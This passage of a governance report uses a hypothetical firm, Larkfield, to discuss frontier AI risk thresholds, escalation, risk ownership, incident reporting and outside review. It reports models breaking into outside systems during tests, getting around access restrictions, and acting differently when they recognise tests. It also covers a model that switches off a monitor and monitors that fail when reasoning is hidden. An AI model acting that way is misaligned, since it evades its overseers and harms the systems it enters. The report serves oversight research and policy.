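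Larkfield therefore has to start building better screening well before its model reaches the capability threshold. Suppose a score of 60 on a laboratory test marks that threshold, scores rise by five points a month, and the screening takes four months to build. Work has to begin when the score reaches 40. If Larkfield tests only every two months, the score could rise another ten points before anyone sees it, so the amber threshold should be 30. Anthropic's first policy had a fixed safety buffer for this purpose, but the company dropped it in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure.

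A developer can also weaken the action a threshold triggers without changing the threshold. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but outsiders can rely less on a threshold that leads to plans than on one that blocks a release.

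### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure faster research

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at the point where a generational gain, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, it would now take four. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

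If "several months" means three, OpenAI's models would improve as much as they would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace before the company could be sure it had crossed the threshold. The framework calls this measure a lagging indicator and offers a leading one as an alternative, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

Anthropic's threshold is lower and allows for forecasts. The company can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

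- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

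Researchers would have to speed up even more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the experiments don't speed up, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much work (3²). Cotra puts the range at about four to nine times, and perhaps ten once researchers have made the easiest discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Even these rough figures show that Larkfield can't use a staff survey as its indicator, because researchers who feel twice as productive are probably far from doubling the pace of progress.

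Anthropic revised the second route in April 2026 and again on 8 July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown, because there is no particular reason to expect further acceleration. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate and AI brings it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace, but the company does not count this as crossing the threshold.

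That fits a threshold designed to detect runaway self-improvement. It would not detect whether a company's staff depended on AI for most of their research and could no longer check it properly. Larkfield should track that separately, for example by measuring the share of research done by AI, a measure Anthropic now publishes.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" and concluded that the company had not met the threshold. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

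METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its review of 5 November, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July, though it agreed that the risk was low. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

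The risk can be low even when a threshold has been crossed, because the threshold concerns how soon dangerous abilities might arrive, while the risk rating concerns what the July models could do. Similarly, Calder's payments team can have a red workload reading on a day when no money goes astray. METR had been more critical of the evidence for the previous rating. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

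The same day, METR also published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study found that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the study, read it as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

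With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. A developer could trigger an amber alert when the *top* of the range reaches the threshold. The top of METR's range is 1.5 times its central estimate, so a range of the same proportions would reach 2 when the central estimate was about 1.33. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own documents had given a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's study, and then one of about 1.7, so this rule would have triggered amber earlier. The rule would also produce more false alarms, which is tolerable if amber leads only to extra measurement and early work on security.

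In the amended prospectus for its share sale dated 2 November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the version dated 10 November, it said that it had. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the second version, it said in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. About a week after the 10 November version, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

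Relying on a forecast was reasonable because, as the prospectus acknowledges, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and Anthropic had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and METR could not publish some of the material, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

### What the threshold set in motion

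Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists things the company plans to do at that level:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff and by the models themselves
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
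- get better at finding bypasses than its bug bounty participants, a goal it has since completed for biological weapons
- report on all of this, subject to outside review

Two stronger duties depend on whether a *model* is "highly capable", which the policy defines as crossing the same threshold. Anthropic must send any risk report on such a model to an outside reviewer if the public version has significant redactions. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

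The November determination concerned the pace of research and future models, and according to the latest system card, Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether either duty applies yet. The delay also depends on knowing what rivals have, including unreleased models. FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached, but that alone does not clearly show how soon Google will reach them.

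Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and on 2 December its policy page still listed the July version as current. Larkfield could avoid this uncertainty by writing down in advance what each reading triggers, including readings based on forecasts.

### Signals that sat in the logs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's own transcripts had contained evidence of its incidents for months before anyone looked.

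A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic eventually searched would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three incidents it found there. For events this rare, a developer has to check every run automatically.

Checking the network may also be easier than checking the transcripts, because nobody has to work out what the model was trying to do. Larkfield could count connections from its test environment to outside addresses, which should be zero, and automatically cut the connection at the first one. Before each test, it could also try to reach a harmless outside address from that environment and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

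After an incident, outsiders need to know how far the search went. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that it said the company had not fully answered. They included which models and what period the 141,006 runs covered, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and whether it could now say that these three incidents were the only ones. Larkfield should record the same details with its incident count, because a count of three means little to a reader who doesn't know how many runs the company searched or how likely the search was to recognise an incident.

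Time to containment has a similar gap. Staff might shut down a test within ten minutes of noticing a problem that began four months earlier. Larkfield should therefore report both the time from the problem's start to its discovery and the time from discovery to shutdown.

### When the readings lose their meaning

Capability tests stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would take a person 16 hours or more, so METR could not give a precise figure for Claude Mythos Preview. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks has about a 19% chance of solving at least four of the five, and the same chance of solving at most one. According to a Benzinga story on Webull, Anthropic said in its August report that its most concrete tests of research ability had begun to saturate, and the company lowered its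 confidence in its conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on its tests of public models up to November, adds that these abilities are "getting harder to measure".

A high score on a saturated test can't show that a model is safely below a threshold. Larkfield could retire a test once models pass 80% of it, and treat the indicator as amber until Larkfield has a harder test. Otherwise, the reading would stay flat while the model kept improving.

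Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model takes improper actions in 5% of ordinary tasks but recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see improper actions in only 2% of tests (0.4 × 5%). If the next model recognised 80% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 1% with no improvement in ordinary use. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Larkfield should estimate the recognition rate alongside the score, and compare test results with what its monitors find in everyday internal use.

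Those monitors may miss more misbehaviour if models write down less of their reasoning. METR's tests of Anthropic's monitoring suggested that misbehaviour is much easier to catch when the monitor can see a model's reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of improper actions when it can read the reasoning and 40% when it can't. If the previous model always wrote out its reasoning and a new one does so in only half of its tasks, the share caught will fall from 90% to 65%. The recorded count of misaligned actions would then fall by more than a quarter even if the new model misbehaved as often as the old one. To detect this, Larkfield could plant staged misbehaviour in its logs and track the share that the monitor finds, with and without the reasoning.

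Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company made this ability a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the levels of ability it had first considered called for those safeguards. The July 2026 change to the research threshold took effect one week before the date when METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed it.

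Mowshowitz describes rules of this kind as serious but not literal, and expects developers to adjust a threshold when crossing it looks harmless. A company that learns its threshold measures the wrong thing ought to fix it. Anthropic publishes its reasons for changes, and the July change doesn't seem to have helped it avoid the threshold, because it declared the threshold met four months later. But a company that writes its own definition also benefits from loosening it. Larkfield could apply both the old and new definitions for a year after any change and publish both results, so readers could see whether the change affected the outcome.

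### One ladder for every indicator

Larkfield could use the same three levels for all eight indicators, because its staff would struggle to remember a different procedure for each one.

| Level | Examples of triggers | Who acts, and how fast | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | Capability score reaches the early-warning level; top of the range for research speed-up reaches 2; a key safety action is 30 days late | The risk owner, within five working days | Check the reading, measure more often and start work on the next safeguard |
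| Red | Bypass rate above 1%; a route has under 99.9% coverage; a model tries to get around a control; central estimate of speed-up reaches 2 | The executive in charge of releases, within eight hours | Close the route or feature, or suspend the agents; for a speed-up, tell the board and call in outside reviewers |
| Stop | A route has no working safeguards; a model reaches a real outside system during a test; a new generation is ready before staff have assessed the last one | The safety engineer on duty, within one hour and without asking permission | Shut down the route or test, or hold the new model, and tell the chief executive |

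The deadlines come from Larkfield's limit for biological misuse, a chance of 0.00004 a year. Suppose it lets any one fault use up at most 1% of that, or 0.0000004. With no working safeguards, the risk is 0.004 a year, so a fault would use up its allowance in 0.0001 of a year, or about 53 minutes. If the model is still trained to refuse but the screening is off, the risk is 0.0004 a year, and the allowance lasts almost nine hours. At that rate, a screening gap of eleven months, like Anthropic's, would use up about nine years' worth of Larkfield's whole limit.

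These times run from the start of the fault, not from when somebody notices it, so checking the screening with harmless test requests once a day would be too infrequent. Larkfield could automate the requests and send one through every route every ten minutes.

The deadlines also depend on the invented risk estimates, which could easily be ten times too high or too low. Even if the true risk were a tenth of the estimate, a fault that removed every safeguard would use up its allowance in about nine hours, so a risk committee that meets monthly would still be far too slow.

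Reopening a route should require more approval than closing it. The duty engineer can close a route alone, but the risk owner and someone with no stake in the release should both confirm the repair before it reopens. If the engineer closes a route unnecessarily, its customers lose a few hours of service. Larkfield should accept some of these mistakes and never penalise an engineer for a reasonable one, or the next engineer may wait for permission.

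Holding back a new model puts a developer at a much greater disadvantage, because rivals can use the delay to catch up. Anthropic's argument against acting alone has some force here, but almost none when the action is closing an unmonitored route or halting a faulty test. A legal limit on every developer would reduce the disadvantage of holding back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the proposal would bind his company as well as its competitors. Lawmakers would still need an indicator of research speed that companies could not easily redefine, and outside evaluators with enough access to check it.

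## Who owns a risk that no single team controls, and who is told about it?

Larkfield's escalation ladder sends amber readings to the risk owner. For biological misuse, that is the head of biological safety, whose staff run most of the safeguards. Misalignment is harder to assign because the risk depends on a model's training, its tests and the access staff give it, and different people manage each.

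### Owning, running, challenging and checking

A risk owner has to keep one risk within its limit. A control owner runs one safeguard and has to keep it working. Risk specialists challenge the risk owner's estimates, and auditors independently check that everyone is doing what they agreed to.

Suppose Larkfield's biological screening was off for contractors, as Anthropic's was. The engineer who owns the screening would have to explain the wrong setting. The head of biological safety would have to explain why nobody knew the risk was over its limit. A risk specialist might have caught the fault earlier by asking which routes into the model the tests covered. An auditor might have caught it by comparing a sample of contractors' requests with the screening log.

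It works best when the screening and the risk have different owners. An engineer who owned both would be rating their own filter. The engineer also couldn't accept a weak filter on the grounds that identity checks make up for it, since that decision takes authority over both controls.

### Why misalignment has no natural owner

At least six groups in an AI company hold part of this risk.

| Group | Its part of the risk | What it can't easily see |
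|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Chooses the data the model first learns from | How later training changes the model's behaviour |
| Post-training | Rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest | Whether the model behaves well only when it expects a score |
| Evaluation | Tests the model for bad behaviour | What the model does where nobody tests it |
| Security | Limits what the model can reach | How likely the model is to try to get past those limits |
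| Product | Decides which tools and customers the model gets | Which odd results the testers decided to tolerate |
| Internal users | Give the model work and access to company systems | Whether a strange action is part of a pattern |

Suppose each of six groups reports that its part is sound, and each report has a 95% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A manager who sees six green entries would have roughly a one in four chance of missing a problem, before counting faults that fall between two groups.

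The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests had causes that no single team controlled. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Addressing all of these required the security team to close the test environment off from the internet and better training to make the models less willing to break in.

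The same outside partner had built all four of the evaluations in which Anthropic found break-ins. One of the break-ins dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs from its evaluations. A risk register entry naming the person responsible for that control would have made this clear before anything went wrong.

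### Four possible owners

Larkfield could give misalignment to one executive, the product lead for each model, a safety team or a committee.

| Owner | Authority | Information | Incentive | Who answers after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive over research and product | Can change training, delay a launch or cut a model's access | Mostly second-hand | Wants the launch, but also answers for the harm | The executive |
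| The model's product lead | Can delay the launch, but can't change pretraining or internal use | Good on customers, weak on training | Strong pressure to launch | The product lead, even if the cause was elsewhere |
| A safety team | Often none over launches | The best of the four | Strong reason to look for problems | The team, for a decision it didn't make |
| A committee | Depends on its powers, and it may act slowly | Broad, if members share bad news | Members may protect their own teams | Everyone, so perhaps nobody |

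A safety team knows the most about such a risk, but it may lack the authority to delay a launch. Suppose Larkfield names its head of alignment as the owner but leaves launch decisions to the product lead. On a Thursday, testers find that a new model switched off a monitor in three of 200 tasks. At that rate, a model that does 10,000 tasks a day would switch off a monitor about 150 times a day. The head of alignment wants four weeks to find the cause, but the product lead expects a rival to release a similar model soon and launches on Tuesday as planned.

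If the model later causes serious harm, the board will ask the head of alignment why the risk went over its limit, even though the product lead decided to accept it. The head of alignment could only write a memo or resign, so in practice the product lead owned the risk.

A safety team with a permanent veto might block launches that are safe enough, because it would take the blame for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. An executive who answers for both the product's safety and its usefulness has to weigh one against the other.

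Under Larkfield's ladder, red readings already go to the executive in charge of releases. That executive is the best owner for misalignment risk, provided they also have authority over training and internal use. The head of alignment could handle amber readings and have the power to hold any launch for 14 days. The executive could overrule a hold only in writing, with a copy to the board the same day. A committee drawn from the six groups would still be useful for sharing information, as long as nobody treats it as the owner.

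This arrangement leaves the executive with a conflict of interest, because they gain from launches. The board can reduce it by setting the limit itself and having the risk specialists report to someone else.

### Who can stop a launch?

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework. Under the July 2026 version, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts and handles staff reports of non-compliance. The chief executive and the officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The framework has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

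The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve it in advance only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, which is the argument the company could most easily abuse.

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over as its Responsible Scaling Officer from the chief technology officer. A senior scientist has the knowledge and standing that a risk owner needs, but would be poorly placed to challenge the company's research decisions because they probably helped make some of them.

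Anthropic's leaders have shown that they can stop releases. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it could choose to pause even where its policy didn't require it. A voluntary pause is easy to end, since the policy does not generally require a board vote to resume.

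OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under its April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. Under OpenAI's October 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the board-level Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release. OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the technical work under the framework but does not have the final say on launches.

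Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 framework, a model that has reached a dangerous capability level can be released generally only after an internal governance body accepts the argument that it is safe. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of such bodies, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. A council can draw on wide expertise, but an outsider can't tell from the framework which person would answer for a bad decision.

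All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is more specific about dividing these jobs. Signatories must assign four kinds of responsibility for serious risks:

- oversight, for example by a board committee
- ownership, for example by executives who run research or product development, with some duties passed to their managers
- support and monitoring, for example by a chief risk officer
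- assurance, for example by a head of internal audit

Under the Code, the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also run research, product development or any other core business that could create the risk. Signatories must give the people responsible for managing risk enough money, staff and access to information. The Code does not require a company to give its chief risk officer power over launches, so a chief executive could still overrule a well-staffed safety team.

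### What reaches the board

Routine information reaches the board slowly. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the draft and their comments go to the chief executive and RSO. Those two officers then "promptly" share the report, the comments and their decision with the board and the Trust. Sending the comments is useful because directors can see where staff disagreed, not just the version management approved.

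The complete report must also go to at least 200 employees. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to receive it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely as the company grew. The change protects secrets but leaves fewer people who could notice a misleading omission.

Some information is too urgent to wait for a quarterly meeting, so Larkfield's board could ask to hear within a day about any reading at the "stop" level, any overruled hold, and any discovery that a control had been off while the company was relying on it. A longer list would make the serious cases easier to miss.

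Employees also need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. At Anthropic, staff can report possible breaches of the safety policy anonymously, either to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unproven ones, and hears promptly about any proven breach with a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic said it had added an informal route for employees who weren't sure whether something was a breach. This could help with cases like the contractor gap, where an engineer might notice an odd setting without knowing it broke any rule.

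California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The developer must share the reports with its directors and officers at least quarterly, but a director or officer accused in a report does not receive that report. The law also bars retaliation.

### What reaches governments and the public

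The main reporting duties differ in who receives the information and how quickly.

| Report | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The public, with redactions | Every three to six months |
| SB 53 summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| EU Code model report | The EU's AI Office | Normally by release, with an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, apart from some exceptions |
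| SB 53 critical incident report | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| EU Code serious incident report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Neither law's deadlines would have shortened the roughly seven months between Anthropic's January break-in and its discovery in August.

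The definition of an incident determines whether a company has to report at all, so it matters as much as the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during tests and injured nobody, so the law may not have required a report.

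*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends SB 53's basic approach, in which developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. It also concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a gap in California's definitions could also appear in other states' laws.

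Voluntary reports can cover some smaller cases. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal impact, but it notified each agency and briefed the White House. Such cases are worth reporting because they show how a model behaves before it does serious damage.

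### The terms of outside review

An outside review's terms can limit its independence. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument for METR in October, the company could veto publication or redact any part. The reviewers disclosed this and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing. They made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change any conclusion.

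Even an unused veto should make readers cautious about reviews in general. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and companies block half of those. One in three published reviews would then be critical instead of one in two, and readers couldn't tell from any single published review that others were missing.

METR had better terms for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact information that wasn't public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, which at least tells readers where the evidence is incomplete.

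Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

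When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, the company must give the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board, with only legally necessary redactions. It asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct.

The Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewer. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Claude reviewed the report's misalignment assessment, but a model's review of its own misalignment risk can't count as independent.

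Reviews can influence the company's report. For Anthropic's February report, METR saw a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages left out of the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update its public report in line with changes discussed in that review.

Evaluators may have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it could lose sales if its evaluators made customers distrust the models. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way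 to fund them. It also accepts that hiring evaluators doesn't reduce its own responsibility for safety.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model misses risks from its earlier use inside the company and from weak procedures, such as monitors that don't cover every deployment. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, which is a reason for some caution, but the contractor gap supports its argument.

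Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that outside experts can develop standards by arguing over it. The objection is strong for a claim such as "misalignment risk is low", but weaker for operational claims, since an evaluator with enough access can already check whether a monitor runs on every route or whether a launch had the required approval. Larkfield could start with those checks and publish as much of the evidence for its broader claims as security allows.

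### Is every three months often enough?

Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. The 30-day gap is the longest its policy allows, and Mowshowitz thought it now seemed long. METR's reviews followed on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after publication. By the second review, the evidence about the models was almost four months old. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in its share prospectus that it had met the research threshold.

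If Anthropic took the full six months between reports, the latest assessment could be about seven months old just before the next one came out. A developer that released a model every month would have released about seven models since the date it covered.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and its policy requires a separate risk analysis when a newly released model is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For models that only its staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But a series of small improvements could avoid triggering a new analysis if the model in each system card became the new baseline. After eight releases, each 10% more capable than the one before, the latest model would be more than twice as capable as the starting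 model (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even if no single step looked significant. Larkfield could avoid this by comparing every new model with the one in its last full report.

Producing full reports more often can make them less thorough. Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late and then moved to a six-month interval, because the three-month interval had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Similarly, a rushed monthly report might repeat the previous month's argument and change only the model names.

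Different information also goes out of date at different speeds. Larkfield can check every ten minutes whether its screening is running. It can revise the relevant part of its risk assessment before each release and whenever a model gets new tools or wider access inside the company. A full report every three months would then be enough for rechecking the threat models, comparing past ratings with what happened, and reviewing who should own each risk.

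## What does the public record show about frontier AI developers' use of these tools?

No frontier AI developer appears to have published its risk register, a statement of the probability of disaster it would accept, or a regularly updated dashboard of key risk indicators. Several have published something close to one of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the examples in the table.

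| Tool | Closest public equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | NVIDIA says it keeps a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards"; Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of several harms from low to very high | NVIDIA's actual entries; step-by-step risk models behind Cohere's ratings |
| Risk appetite statement | Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent; OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars | The probability that either company would accept |
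| Indicator dashboard | Anthropic publishes measurements of how much of its research AI performs and how well it oversees its agents | Misuse, such as how often attackers get past the safeguards |

A company may have a register and keep it private for good reasons. An attacker who read Larkfield's would learn that nobody has tested the company's identity checks and that its screening may miss contractors. Larkfield could still publish its tolerance, which would help an attacker very little.

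### What each kind of document can prove

In the version of its safety framework that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to keep catastrophic risks "below acceptable levels". That same month, its biological filters began missing all contractor traffic, and the public learned of this only from the company's August 2026 risk report.

Risk reports therefore provide some evidence of practice, but they are the company's own account. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes the reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they "largely rely on self-reporting". Outside reviewers can test parts of that account, as METR did when its researcher tried to fool Anthropic's monitors. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures. This can show that staff completed a risk assessment,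 but not that the assessment was right.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short during its framework's first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques out of some tests, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Without repeated attempts, an indicator can be far too low. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, it will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much, but concluded that it needed a better way to track its compliance.

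### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba had done neither. The results therefore describe the companies most willing to publish a framework.

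The researchers used 65 weighted criteria in four groups, and each group counts equally towards the total. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well, and 100% if there is almost no room for improvement. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
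|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
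| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best of every peer | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% | 51% |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best framework on every criterion. In governance, for example, it would combine OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the management risk committee at G42 (an Emirati company) and Anthropic's protections for staff who report breaches. It would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. The researchers suggest that companies have been slow to adopt existing governance practices, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

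The 28% in that row for analysing risks looks too low. It is the same as OpenAI's score, even though the researchers rate other companies above OpenAI on several criteria in this group. G42, for instance, gets 90% for describing how secure its models must be at each level of capability, while OpenAI gets 10%. A company that combined the best practices of both would have to score higher than OpenAI. If the correct figure were 40%, the overall figure would rise only from 51% to 54%, so the main result would hold. But companies may have more to learn from one another about risk analysis than the study implies.

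### What the frameworks leave out

None of the twelve companies states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Meta scores highest on tolerances, with 22%, because it describes specific outcomes such as widespread economic damage from scams. Almost no company gets any credit for seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind writes that its misalignment thresholds are exploratory and have no acceptance criteria.

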